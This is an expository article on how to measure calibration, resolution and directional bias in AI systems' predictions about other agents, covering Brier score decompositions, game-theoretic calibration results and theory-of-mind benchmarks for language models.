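# Measuring calibration and bias in AI systems' models of other agents

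## What it means for an AI system to have a wrong picture of another agent

AI systems that deal with people or other AI systems act partly on predictions about what those agents know, want, can do and will do next. Research on how good these predictions are takes its scoring rules from weather forecasting and many of its experiments from psychology and game theory. Its basic question is whether a system's confidence in its predictions about another agent matches how often those predictions are correct.

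*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses AI agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. A buying agent like this might consider a final offer of $8.80 a crate to a supplier who is asking $10. It cannot see the lowest price the supplier would take, which may be $8.50 or $9, so it has to estimate the probability that the supplier will walk away. In the terms of *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, the supplier has a walkaway payoff, and no rational supplier accepts a deal worth less than that.

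Suppose the agent estimates a 5% chance that the supplier will walk away, and makes the offer. If suppliers in this position actually leave 30% of the time, the agent will keep losing orders that another few cents would have saved. If it estimates 30% when the chance is really 5%, it will often pay those cents for nothing. One negotiation isn't enough to tell which error the agent is making, since some suppliers walk away even when the chance really is 5%. Finding out takes many negotiations, with the agent's estimate recorded before each reply.

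### Agent models and what they predict

An agent model is whatever a system uses, stated or internal, to predict another agent's beliefs, goals, abilities or actions. The other agent may be a person or an AI system. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) describes the general form as a function that takes some part of an interaction's history and returns a prediction about the other agent. An agent model can be very crude. In "fictitious play", a method from early game theory, each player predicts the other's moves only from how often the other has made each move before. In a language model, an AI system trained to produce text, the agent model may be something nobody wrote down. Researchers can ask the language model for its prediction, which gives a stated belief, or try to decode an internal belief from the network's activations.

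Two older terms overlap with this one. Opponent modelling means predicting another player's strategy or next action from past play. The name comes from games such as chess, and researchers kept it when they began modelling partners too. Theory of mind is the ability to infer what another agent believes, wants or intends. Premack and Woodruff (1978), in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, showed an adult chimpanzee videotapes of a person facing a problem, such as being locked in a cage, and then offered it photographs, one of which showed the solution, such as a key. The chimpanzee consistently picked the right photograph. They called this ability a "theory" because mental states can't be observed directly and because a system of inferences about them can be used to predict behaviour.

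Good prediction doesn't require theory of mind. A supplier who has walked out of every December negotiation will probably do it again, and a program can learn that without representing the supplier's motive. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) make the same point about language models in *Position*, noting that a predictor may rely on a variable that merely correlates with what the other agent is considering.

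Quite different things can be the target of a prediction, and they differ in how anyone finds out the answer.

| What the system predicts | In the supplier's case | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| The next action | Will the supplier walk away after this offer? | The supplier's reply |
| A hidden fact | What is the lowest price the supplier would take? | The supplier's books |
| A belief | Does the supplier think the buyer has a rival bid? | The supplier's own word, at best |
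| An ability | Can the supplier deliver 5,000 crates by March? | The delivery |
| The reliability of a report | When the supplier mentions other buyers, how often is that true? | A record of past statements and what became of them |

Many researchers use programmed opponents because an agent's beliefs and hidden facts are otherwise hard to check. For *TERMS-Bench*, a test of bargaining, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote a simulated trading partner with a secret price limit, degree of urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive), and asked language models to estimate all three during the negotiation. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had language models play hide-and-seek against algorithms that hold explicit beliefs about their opponent, and the researchers could look up those beliefs for every round.

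### Overconfidence, dismissiveness and directional bias

An AI system is overconfident about another agent when its stated confidence in its predictions about that agent exceeds their accuracy. For example, a buying agent is overconfident if it assigns 95% confidence to each prediction and is right 70% of the time.

Dismissiveness means giving another agent's evidence, ability or likely action less weight than the record warrants or, in the extreme case, no weight at all. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) shows why the extreme case should be treated separately. In the experiment, a language model is given a report about the colour of a drawn chip and has to estimate how reliable the reporter is. An estimate between one half and one discounts the report but still uses it. An estimate of exactly one half makes the report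 worthless, because it is then equally likely to be true or false. A system that refuses to judge the reporter ends up at one half, and the share of cases in which it refuses is its decline rate. Auditors commonly drop refusals from the analysis because they look neutral, so the analysis misses the information lost when the system ignores a report.

An AI system has directional bias when it overestimates or underestimates how often other agents do something, such as walk out, betray someone or make a mistake. The signed error measures this bias. It is the average of the predicted probability minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't.

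These faults often travel together, but they needn't. Take 100 suppliers, of whom 30 walk away, and three buying agents.

- The first agent flatly predicts that 30 particular suppliers will leave and the other 70 will stay. Only 10 of the 30 leave, along with 20 of the supposedly safe ones. The average prediction is exactly right, so the signed error is zero. The agent was certain every time and wrong 40 times. It is overconfident without any lean.
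- Another agent gives every supplier a 40% chance of leaving. It is therefore 60% confident that each one will stay, and 70% do, so it is if anything underconfident. Yet it overestimates walk-outs by ten percentage points.
- The last agent gives every supplier 30%. Its average is right and its confidence matches its accuracy. But suppose the suppliers who mentioned another buyer left far more often than the rest. This agent heard them say so and gave it no weight, which makes it dismissive and nothing else.

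An audit that computes only the signed error would pass the first and last agents. An audit that only compares confidence with accuracy would also pass the last agent, and it would not show the direction of the middle agent's errors.

### How to score a set of predictions

A ten-round game illustrates the standard arithmetic. In each round a player either cooperates or defects, and the player defects in three of the ten. Before each round, forecasters A, B and C each state a probability of defection. A always says 0.9. B always says 0.3. C says 0.75 in four of the rounds, three of which are defections, and 0 in the other six.

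The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A's squared error is 0.01 for each of the three defections and 0.81 for each of the seven cooperative rounds, which averages 0.57. B scores 0.21. C's squared error is 0.0625 for each of its three hits, 0.5625 for its one false alarm and zero for the rest, which averages 0.075.

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. B is calibrated because the player defects in 30% of the rounds to which B gave 0.3. C is also calibrated, at both of the probabilities it uses. But C's forecasts are very useful for deciding when to be on guard, while B's are useless for this because they lack resolution. Resolution is how well forecasts separate the cases in which an event happens from those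 in which it doesn't.

The Brier score contains both qualities, and a few lines of algebra, which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out in full, pull them apart. Collect all the rounds in which a forecaster stated the same probability p, and let q be the share of those rounds that ended in defection. The average squared error in that group is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first part is the group's miscalibration. The second part depends on how mixed the group's outcomes are, and it shrinks as the forecaster sorts rounds into groups that are nearly all defection or nearly all cooperation. Averaging over groups, weighted by size, and comparing each q with the overall rate of 0.3 gives

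**Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base uncertainty**

Calibration error is the weighted average of (p − q)². Resolution is the weighted average of (q − 0.3)². For example, C's resolution is 0.4 × (0.75 − 0.3)² + 0.6 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.135. Base uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and depends only on the player.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score | Signed error |
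|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 0.9 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.57 | +0.6 |
| B: always 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| C: 0.75 or 0 | 0 | 0.135 | 0.21 | 0.075 | 0 |

Whatever q is, (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q, so a forecaster gains nothing under this score by exaggerating or hedging.

The Brier score can also be split into the variance of the errors plus the square of the signed error, which is the starting point of *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Hebling Vieira, 2026). A's signed error of 0.6 adds 0.36 to its score, which is the whole difference between A and B. The buying agent that named the wrong 30 suppliers has a Brier score of 0.40 and a signed error of zero, so its score comes entirely from the variance. If an agent overestimates walk-outs by small suppliers and underestimates them by large ones, its signed error may also average out to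 zero, and only separate figures for each group will show the two biases.

A Brier score means little without a baseline, a simple predictor that an agent model must beat to count as informative. Always forecasting 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. Always forecasting the average rate, as B does, scores exactly the base uncertainty. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses this second score as the test of a useful forecast, which passes only if its resolution exceeds its calibration error. The comparison matters most for rare events. If 2% of suppliers walk away, a Brier score of 0.03 looks excellent, but a constant forecast of 0.02 would do better, scoring just under 0.02.

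B has an unfair advantage because it uses an average that nobody knows until the game is over. Xie and colleagues therefore use a baseline that counts only the other player's past moves, and score it on the same decisions as the language model. For a negotiating assistant that predicts whether an offer will succeed, Jiang and Wang (2026) propose two baselines in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*. The first uses the conversation but not the move under consideration, and the second uses only the average success rate of each kind of move. An assistant that beats only the first may have learned that concessions tend to work without learning anything about this particular counterpart.

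Calibration can badly mislead when reported without the other quantities. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) used predictions from seven image classifiers to re-examine a correction method that an earlier paper had praised for its low calibration error. On one standard set of images, the method cut calibration error to about a seventh, but the Brier score more than doubled and accuracy fell from 95% to 89%, because the correction had destroyed much of the classifiers' resolution. The same arithmetic applies to models that predict other agents. An agent model that falls back on B's constant 0.3 will also look perfectly calibrated.

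Ten rounds are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few to support a conclusion. If the real chance of defection in each of C's four suspicious rounds had been 50%, there would still have been about a 31% chance of three or more defections.

### Good results from a wrong agent model

A system can win its games or close its deals despite having a wrong picture of the other agent, because very different predictions often lead to the same action. Checking only those results would be much less work, but it would miss such errors. Xie and colleagues point out that in hide-and-seek with two hiding places, the best move depends only on whether the forecast is above or below 0.5. If the true probability is 0.6, a seeker who believes 0.55 and one who believes 0.99 look in the same place and earn the same payoff. Similarly, the buying agent makes the $8.80 offer whenever it predicts a walk-out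 probability below some threshold, so a successful deal doesn't show whether it predicted 1% or 10%.

An AI system can win by luck even when its picture of its opponent is wrong. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) describes a game of modified chess in which a player wins by capturing whichever enemy piece secretly holds royal status. The language model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a 70% probability that the royal piece was on one square, 20% that it was on another and 0% that it was on a third. It then captured the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons, and the game was recorded as a win because that piece was the royal one.

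Bargaining results also show, on a larger scale, that a system can perform well without an accurate picture of its partner. Zhang and colleagues ran 13 language models through 1,800 negotiations each. Where a deal was possible, 12 of the 13 closed one at least 95% of the time. A fixed rule that gave up 30% of its remaining room at every offer closed 99.9% of possible deals with no model of the other agent. The share of the available gain that a system captured is a more demanding measure, but it didn't track the accuracy of stated beliefs either. Grok 4.20 had the lowest error about its partner's hidden traits (0.212) but captured 60% of the gain, less than the 64% captured by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest error (0.271).

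A poor result does not prove that the agent model was wrong. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026), copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated car sales, and one side sometimes received a ranked summary of what the other wanted. The informed side identified those priorities early and accurately in its written reasoning. Yet when only the seller had the summary, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than without the summary. This is a belief-action gap, a difference between what a system's belief implies it should do and what it does.

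Riemer and colleagues found that older language models could predict another agent's behavior and still fail to act on the prediction. Against an opponent that played the same move in rock-paper-scissors for 100 rounds, LLaMA-2 70B predicted the next move correctly 97% of the time but scored 0.97 points per round less than the best reply would have, about the same as random play. Newer models show the same gap on harder tasks. In *EnactToM* (2026), seven language models, including Gemini-Pro and o3, answered an average of 45% of belief questions correctly on a set of hard coordination tasks, but none could complete those tasks reliably.

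Most evaluations of AI systems meant to predict others don't measure the forecasts themselves. Jiang and Wang classified 106 such evaluations published from 1999 to 2026. The largest group, 40, measured task success. Only two compared an explicit forecast with a real person's response to a move that the system or the experimenter had chosen, and neither involved a language model. The sample doesn't represent the whole field, and Jiang and Wang found both cases only in a late, targeted search, so there may be others. Still, claims that an AI system understands the people it deals with usually rest on tests that don't make this comparison.

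We can still learn a lot about agent models from those other tests. The evidence comes from theory, questions about characters in stories, records of what people and AI systems did, games in which the experimenter knows the other player's rule or secret, experiments that change only the description of the other agent, measurements of a network's internal activity, and investigations of road collisions.

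## What theory says about calibrated predictions of other players

In the 1990s, game theorists worked out what happens when players who meet repeatedly make calibrated predictions about each other. Their theorems also show that a good calibration score can prove little about how well a player understands its opponent.

In *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, Foster and Vohra (1997) considered two players who repeatedly play the same game. Before each round, each player forecasts the other's move with a rule that is calibrated in the long run, then makes the move that would earn the most in that round if the forecast were right. Foster and Vohra proved that the limit points of play, meaning the frequencies of moves to which the game keeps returning, are correlated equilibria.

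### How calibration leads to a correlated equilibrium

Suppose a buyer and a supplier bargain every week, and each can concede or hold firm. Each cell gives the buyer's payoff first.

| | Supplier concedes | Supplier holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer concedes | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Buyer holds firm | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose an umpire picks one of the three cells other than 0, 0, each with probability one third, and tells each player only its own move. If the umpire tells the buyer to hold firm, the buyer knows that the supplier will concede, so the buyer gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. If the umpire tells the buyer to concede, the supplier is equally likely to concede or hold firm, so conceding gives the buyer 4 on average and holding firm gives 3.5. The buyer never gains by disobeying, and neither does the supplier. A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over pairs of moves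 with this property. In this one, each player averages 5.

A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players choose independently and each one's strategy is a best reply to the other's. In one Nash equilibrium of this game, each player holds firm a third of the time and gets an average payoff of about 4.67.

Repeated play has no umpire, but both players' forecasts depend on the same history, which can coordinate their moves much as an umpire would.

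1. Take all the rounds in which the buyer conceded. It conceded because it thought the supplier had at least a one-in-three chance of holding firm, which is the point at which conceding becomes the better move. Say it forecast 40% in half of these rounds and 60% in the other half.
2. The forecasts are calibrated, so the supplier really did hold firm in 40% of the one group and 60% of the other, or 50% overall.
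3. A move that is best against both 40% and 60% is also best against any mixture of the two, because expected payoffs are linear in the probabilities. Conceding was therefore the best reply to what the supplier actually did across those rounds.
4. The same argument covers the buyer's other move and both of the supplier's. Neither player could have gained by consistently replacing one of its moves with another, which is the umpire's condition.

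Play may drift from one correlated equilibrium to another, but its distance from the set of them shrinks to zero.

Some natural forecasting rules don't meet the theorem's condition. Foster and Vohra discuss Lloyd Shapley's game with three moves per player, where both players use fictitious play, forecasting each other's moves from their overall past frequencies. The players cycle through six pairs of moves, staying longer at each pair every time around, and never come close to a correlated equilibrium. By the theorem, their forecasts can't all be calibrated.

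### Calibrated players can still do badly

A correlated equilibrium can be poor for everyone. Suppose the buyer and the supplier can each invest in a shared ordering system. If both invest, each earns 4. A side that invests alone earns 0, and a side that doesn't invest earns 2 whatever the other does. Now suppose each predicts a 0% chance that the other will invest. Then neither ever invests, so both keep earning 2 and their forecasts get perfect Brier scores. Perhaps the supplier would have invested after seeing the buyer do so once, but the buyer never invests and so never learns this.

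Calibration alone does not steer players away from such outcomes. Foster and Vohra proved that in almost every game, calibrated rules can lead to any of the correlated equilibria, good or bad. They also give an unusual game in which calibrated play ends with each player earning 1 and cannot reach a correlated equilibrium that would earn each of them 2. The better equilibrium requires one player to mix evenly between two moves that look equally good, and a player who always breaks ties the same way never does that.

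Calibration is also only a property of long-run averages, so a calibrated player can miss an obvious pattern. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players forecast a 50% chance of heads in every round, and both play heads on even rounds and tails on odd ones. Their forecasts are calibrated because each plays heads half the time, but they have zero resolution, like any constant forecast. The player who needs a mismatch loses every round to an opponent who just alternates. Foster and Vohra use this example to show why their theorem needs a fixed rule for breaking ties.

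### Calibration without knowledge of the other player

Foster and Vohra also proved that a forecaster that randomises can become calibrated whatever the opponent does. The forecaster needs only the record of past rounds, and doesn't have to know the opponent's payoffs or assume that the opponent is rational. It does have to keep each forecast hidden until the opponent has moved.

In their method, the forecaster chooses from a fixed list of values, such as 0%, 10% and 20%. For each pair of values, it keeps a running total, known as regret, of how much lower its squared error would have been if it had replaced one value with the other throughout. For example, one total records how much it would have reduced its squared error by forecasting 50% every time it forecast 30%. Before each round, it chooses its forecast at random, with probabilities that balance these regrets against each other. With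 k values on the list, no regret can then exceed √(2kT) after T rounds, so the average regret per round falls towards zero.

A forecasting method with low regret must be calibrated. If events it forecast at 30% happened half the time, changing all those forecasts to 50% would have cut the squared error by an average of 0.04 per forecast. Regret would then grow in proportion to the number of such forecasts, which the method rules out.

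So a system can pass a long calibration test against one opponent without knowing anything about why that opponent acts as it does. However, the guaranteed bound on average error shrinks slowly. Dai and Fishelson (2026) proved in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* that some forecaster can limit the growth of its total calibration error over T rounds to about T^0.663, a slight improvement on the classical exponent of 2/3. At that rate, cutting the average error to a tenth takes roughly 930 times as many rounds. This bound is for the worst possible opponent, and many real opponents are easier.

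### When the other player sees the forecast

Hiding the forecast is essential to that result. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, describe an agent who hears the forecast first and makes the event happen only if the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Choosing the forecast at random doesn't help if the agent hears it before acting. A forecaster that doesn't randomise has the same problem even if it keeps its forecast secret, because the agent can work out the forecast by running the same procedure. This could easily happen between two AI systems built on the same language model.

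Foster and Hart solve this by changing the test. The ordinary calibration score evaluates forecasts of 29.99% and 30.01% separately, whereas smooth calibration pools forecasts that are close together. In their example, a forecaster says 30.01% on 200 days, of which 10 are rainy, and 29.99% on 100 days, of which 80 are rainy. Each forecast is badly off on its own, but 90 of the 300 days combined are rainy, which is exactly 30%. Foster and Hart proved that a forecaster can guarantee smooth calibration without randomising, even if the other agent sees every forecast before acting. Against the contrarian agent, the forecaster can alternate between 50.01% and 49.99%. The event then happens half the time, and every forecast is close to 50%.

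That forecaster passed the test but learned nothing useful. Anyone who knew how the contrarian reacts could predict every move it makes from the published forecast.

Pooling is still sensible for ordinary data. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) considers an event that happens exactly half the time. A constant forecast of 50% has no calibration error, but adding a tiny, different amount to each forecast puts every round in its own group, and the error jumps to about 0.5 per round. Ji and Gu also note that, against fair coin flips, a forecaster can shade its predictions slightly to offset past errors and, over a long run, get a lower smooth calibration error than one that always gives the true probability of 50%.

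Making forecasts public also changes which equilibrium play approaches. With hidden calibrated forecasts, only the long-run average of play approaches a correlated equilibrium. With deterministic public forecasts, play is close to a Nash equilibrium in nearly every round, as *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) explains. Kakade and Foster's *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* attributes this to all the players seeing the same forecast of everyone's moves and replying to it independently. If a forecast is used often and comes true, each player's behaviour is a best reply to the others' behaviour, which is what a Nash equilibrium means.

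Many agents react less strongly to a forecast than the contrarian does. Suppose a supplier learns that the buyer puts the chance of a walk-out at p, and then leaves with probability 0.8 − 0.6p, because a worried buyer tends to improve its offer. If the buyer forecasts 20%, the supplier leaves 68% of the time, but a forecast of 50% matches the actual rate. Economists have argued about such cases since 1928, when Oskar Morgenstern claimed that published economic forecasts defeat themselves. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts that three later economists replied that if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, some forecast must equal the outcome it causes.

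Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can find calibrated predictions efficiently even if the reaction to a forecast isn't continuous, but also that these predictions may be the worst available. In his example, the event's probability is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. A forecaster that mixes 50% with values just above it is almost perfectly calibrated but has a squared error (Brier score) of about 0.25. One that always predicts 0% makes the event happen only 1% of the time and has a squared error of 0.01. A system can therefore improve its Brier score by pushing other agents into predictable behaviour, which may be good or bad for those agents and isn't the same as understanding them.

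### When the real opponent was ruled out from the start

The results so far concern forecasters that correct themselves from their own errors. A Bayesian player instead starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the strategies its opponent might be using, and updates it after each move. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that such players eventually predict each other's play accurately, provided that their starting beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually in use, a condition usually called a "grain of truth". Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, makes this condition precise by requiring that any event to which a player's prior assigns probability zero really has probability zero.

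An agent's predictions can stay wrong if its prior excludes the other player's true behaviour. Suppose a buying agent believes that a supplier is one of two equally likely types, one that walks out after 10% of low offers and one that walks out after 20%. The real supplier walks out after 60%. After 50 low offers and 30 walk-outs, Bayes' rule gives odds of about 100 million to one in favour of the 20% type. The agent is now almost certain, and it will go on forecasting 20% however many walk-outs it sees. Because both types sometimes walk out, no single walk-out contradicts its beliefs.

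Suppose the agent also considers a third possibility, a supplier who leaves 60% of the time, and gives it a prior probability of one in a million. After the same 50 offers, this type has a probability of about 99.7%. Even without singling out the 60% rate in advance, an agent that starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely will forecast just under 60% by this point.

The condition is harder to meet when both players are learning, because each player's list of possible opponents has to include one who is reasoning about that player. Kang recounts a proof by Nachbar that players can't in general keep the truth among their hypotheses and also reply optimally in every situation that might arise. Later work by Norman avoids this contradiction in many games by requiring accuracy only along the path that play takes. That weaker requirement wouldn't help the mistrustful buyer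 and supplier, because they never take the path on which both invest.

Kang also tested the theory on a language model, Qwen 3.5-27B, with copies of it playing each other in five repeated games. In the version that follows the theory, the model guessed its opponent's strategy from a short menu designed to satisfy the grain-of-truth condition, so the experiment can't show whether a language model would think of a strategy that nobody had listed. Engineers can also leave out a possibility when they build a model by hand, as they did in a self-driving car whose software made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians.

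### Consequences for the design of a test

A forecaster can't offset its past errors if it never sees them, so auditors can withhold outcomes until the end. They can also test the system for only a few rounds against each of many new opponents, which leaves it little room to offset errors. Ji and Gu cite a procedure that guarantees a total distance from perfect calibration of at most 2√T + 1 over T rounds. This allows an average distance of up to 21 percentage points over 100 rounds, but only about 2 points over 10,000. At least one baseline should use the order of past moves, because in the matching-pennies example a simple count of heads and tails gives 50%, the same as the players' own forecasts.

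Watching two systems play freely doesn't show what either predicts about moves that never occur. To test whether the mistrustful buyer is right about the supplier, an auditor could make the buyer invest in a random tenth of the rounds and record its forecast of the supplier's response each time.

Auditors should pool nearby forecasts into bands and try more than one band width, choosing the widths before seeing the results. A wide band can hide large errors that cancel out, as in the example with 200 days and 100 days.

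Forecasts should normally stay hidden from the other agent during a test. If that agent will see them in real use, the auditor can show it randomly chosen forecasts and measure how its behaviour changes. This helps the auditor tell whether forecasts come true because the system predicts well or because showing them to the agent influences what it does.

The test should include opponents that the system's designers probably didn't anticipate. One warning sign is confidence that keeps rising while the Brier score doesn't improve. Another is an event that happens after the system gave it a probability of 0%. The Brier penalty for such a miss is at most 1, so a few of them can barely change the average over a long test, and auditors should list them separately.

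## Story questions about what characters believe

In a repeated game, a forecaster can become calibrated just by correcting its past errors, without knowing anything about the other player. A system that reads a short story once has no past errors to correct, so it has to work out what a character believes from what that character has seen and heard. Psychologists wrote such stories to test children, and most tests of theory of mind in language models still follow that pattern.

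In the best-known story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The question is where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, and to reach it a reader has to keep track of both where the marble is and where Sally thinks it is. A false belief is useful here because, if Anne had left the marble alone, a reader who never thought about Sally's mind would still have given the right answer.

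### Early successes and altered stories

In early 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved these stories about as well as nine-year-old children. In one, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". After the words "She believes that the bag is full of", GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%.

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) took a story about Sam and a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and changed small details that should have changed the answer about what Sam believes is inside. When the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 still assigned a 95% probability to "chocolate". The probability was 98% when Sam couldn't read, 97% when a friend she believed had told her about the popcorn, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. GPT-3.5 therefore gave high probabilities to wrong answers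 about Sam's beliefs. Ullman argues that a few such failures should outweigh many successes, because a machine that can do 3 × 7 but not 213 × 261 has probably memorised its answers.

Later language models did better. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes work in which many errors on Ullman's stories disappeared once researchers spelled out what the altered facts implied. Some of the failures may therefore have come from trouble reasoning about objects, such as bags and labels, more than from trouble reasoning about beliefs. High scores also warrant some caution. *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation* (Soubki and Rambow, 2025) compared datasets and concluded that those on which language models do well are easier than the others, probably because they contain patterns that reveal the answer.

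### Newer tests of who knows what

One way to catch memorised answers is to change only whether a character sees an object being moved. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) used 192 passages built from 12 scenarios. In one scenario, David stores some wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge either while he is out or while he is there. The study tested 41 open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families.

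Only 14 of the 41 language models reliably changed their answers depending on whether the character was present. Average accuracy was 56.4%, while always naming the original location would have scored 50%. The best model, a version of OLMo 2 13B, scored 74.5%, and people scored 82.7%. Larger models did better, by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, and the sample left out the strongest commercial systems, so the results tell us little about what the best current systems can do.

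This study did record something like confidence. For each passage, Trott and colleagues computed the log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two locations. Log odds of 2 in favour of the garage, for example, correspond to 88% for the garage and 12% for the fridge. But accuracy depends only on which location has the higher probability, so 51% and 99% count the same. The existing data could show whether the 99% answers were right more often than the 51% ones, but the published analysis doesn't include this comparison.

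A language model can also answer correctly when its representation of the characters' beliefs is mostly wrong. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. The model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, but also represent Bob as thinking that Alice believes the ball is in the basket. Bob didn't see the move, so he has no reason to think that.

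In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) asked language models to list all the relevant facts and beliefs in 895 stories from an earlier benchmark, *ToMBench* (2024). They scored each list by combining the share of its items that matched a reference list with the share of reference items it included. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 61.6 out of 100, and correctly answered 80.7% of the ordinary questions about the same stories. Gemma-3 27B came second on the lists but last of nine models on the ordinary questions, with 54.0%. In some stories, a model answered every question correctly but credited a character with knowing about an event the character had missed.

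The researchers also gave ten language models, including GPT-5, 22,343 ready-made statements to classify. No model correctly classified information as private, shared or public more than 75% of the time. Another label records whether a special circumstance such as deception applies. Always giving the most common answer would score 91.5% on this label, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 87.1%.

The scores for the lists depend heavily on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and GPT-5 judged which listed beliefs matched them. When Bawatneh and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with Llama-3.3 70B, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, although the ranking stayed much the same. *OmniToM* does not record a language model's confidence in each belief it lists, so a guess counts as much as a high-confidence answer.

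Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, isolated the same kind of error. Their program, PIP-ToM, keeps a separate record of what each character saw, heard and did. In 50 scenarios, they independently varied where an object went and whether a character saw it move. When the character missed the move, PIP-ToM got the character's belief right 99% of the time, compared with 22% for a version without the separate records. Both versions always tracked the object's real location correctly, so the errors came from attributing the system's own information to the character.

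Liao and colleagues use "evidence calibration" to mean adjusting how much each piece of evidence counts towards an answer. Their main results are accuracies, but PIP-ToM also computes a score for every candidate answer. An auditor could test whether those scores, read as probabilities, match how often the answers are correct.

In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) replaced the story with a one-round game that depends on what each player knows about the other. Two copies of a language model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they win if they choose the same word without communicating. The researchers call the expected word a Schelling point, a choice people can settle on separately because it stands out. For a tailor and a surgeon, the four words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle".

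- If each knows the other's profession, they should choose "stitches", which relates to both.
- If only the tailor knows, they should choose "scalpel". The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, and the tailor can work this out.
- If neither knows, they should choose "bicycle", the only word that has nothing to do with either profession.

Rocca and colleagues ran 1,260 games with 14 language models. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word almost every time in the first two situations. When one player didn't know the other's profession, most of the other models did so in only 20–30% of games, though two players choosing at random would do so in about 6%. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. Usually at least one player chose the word for its own profession.

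The game has only ten scenarios, and the researchers haven't yet tried it on people, so we don't know how many human pairs would settle on "bicycle". They recorded the chosen words and the written reasoning, but no probabilities.

In all these tests, a character either has a piece of information or doesn't, but real evidence is often weaker. In *MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026), Noor believes that her cappuccino contains oat milk. She should change her mind if she tastes almond, but not if she only sees a carton of almond milk nearby, because the carton may have nothing to do with her drink. The researchers gave 2,415 such cases to 18 language models and asked whether the character should revise the belief.

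MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest accuracy, 86%, but it was 46 percentage points better at accepting sufficient evidence than at rejecting plausible evidence that fell short. Chan and colleagues also paired cases that had the same story and differed only in the strength of the cue. On average, language models got both cases in a pair right only 27% of the time. They overestimated how readily people change their minds, whereas GPT-3.5 had underestimated this when it ignored what Sam's friend told her.

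*MuSeToM* has categorical answers, including one for when the character is uncertain, but it doesn't measure the language model's own confidence. Its yes-or-no question can also miss a change in the character's confidence. After seeing the carton, Noor might reasonably go from 95% to 80% sure that the milk is oat, and the correct label would still be "no change" because she still thinks oat is more likely than almond.

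### Turning a right-or-wrong test into a calibration test

An auditor can adapt a benchmark of story questions to test calibration by asking the system for the probability of each belief a character might hold, and by adding stories in which the evidence doesn't settle what the character believes. The auditor then compares the system's probabilities with those the story justifies.

Suppose Sally is in a garden while she's away and, according to the story, on 30% of afternoons she sits facing a window through which she would see Anne move the marble. She believes the marble is in the box if she saw the move, and in the basket if she didn't. Sally is certain either way, but the reader can't tell whether she saw the move, so the justified probability that she believes "box" is 30%.

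The story can also include a clue. When Sally comes back, she gives Anne an annoyed look. The stated chance of this look is 70% if she has seen Anne touch her things and 10% if she hasn't. Out of 100 afternoons, she sees the move on 30 and looks annoyed on 21 of those. She misses it on the other 70 and looks annoyed on 7 of those. So when she looks annoyed, the probability that she saw the move is 21 out of 28, or 75%.

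Here are the answers of two imaginary systems to three versions of the story:

| Version | Justified probability that Sally believes "box" | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No window | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Window | 30% | 1% | 90% |
| Window and annoyed look | 75% | 1% | 99% |

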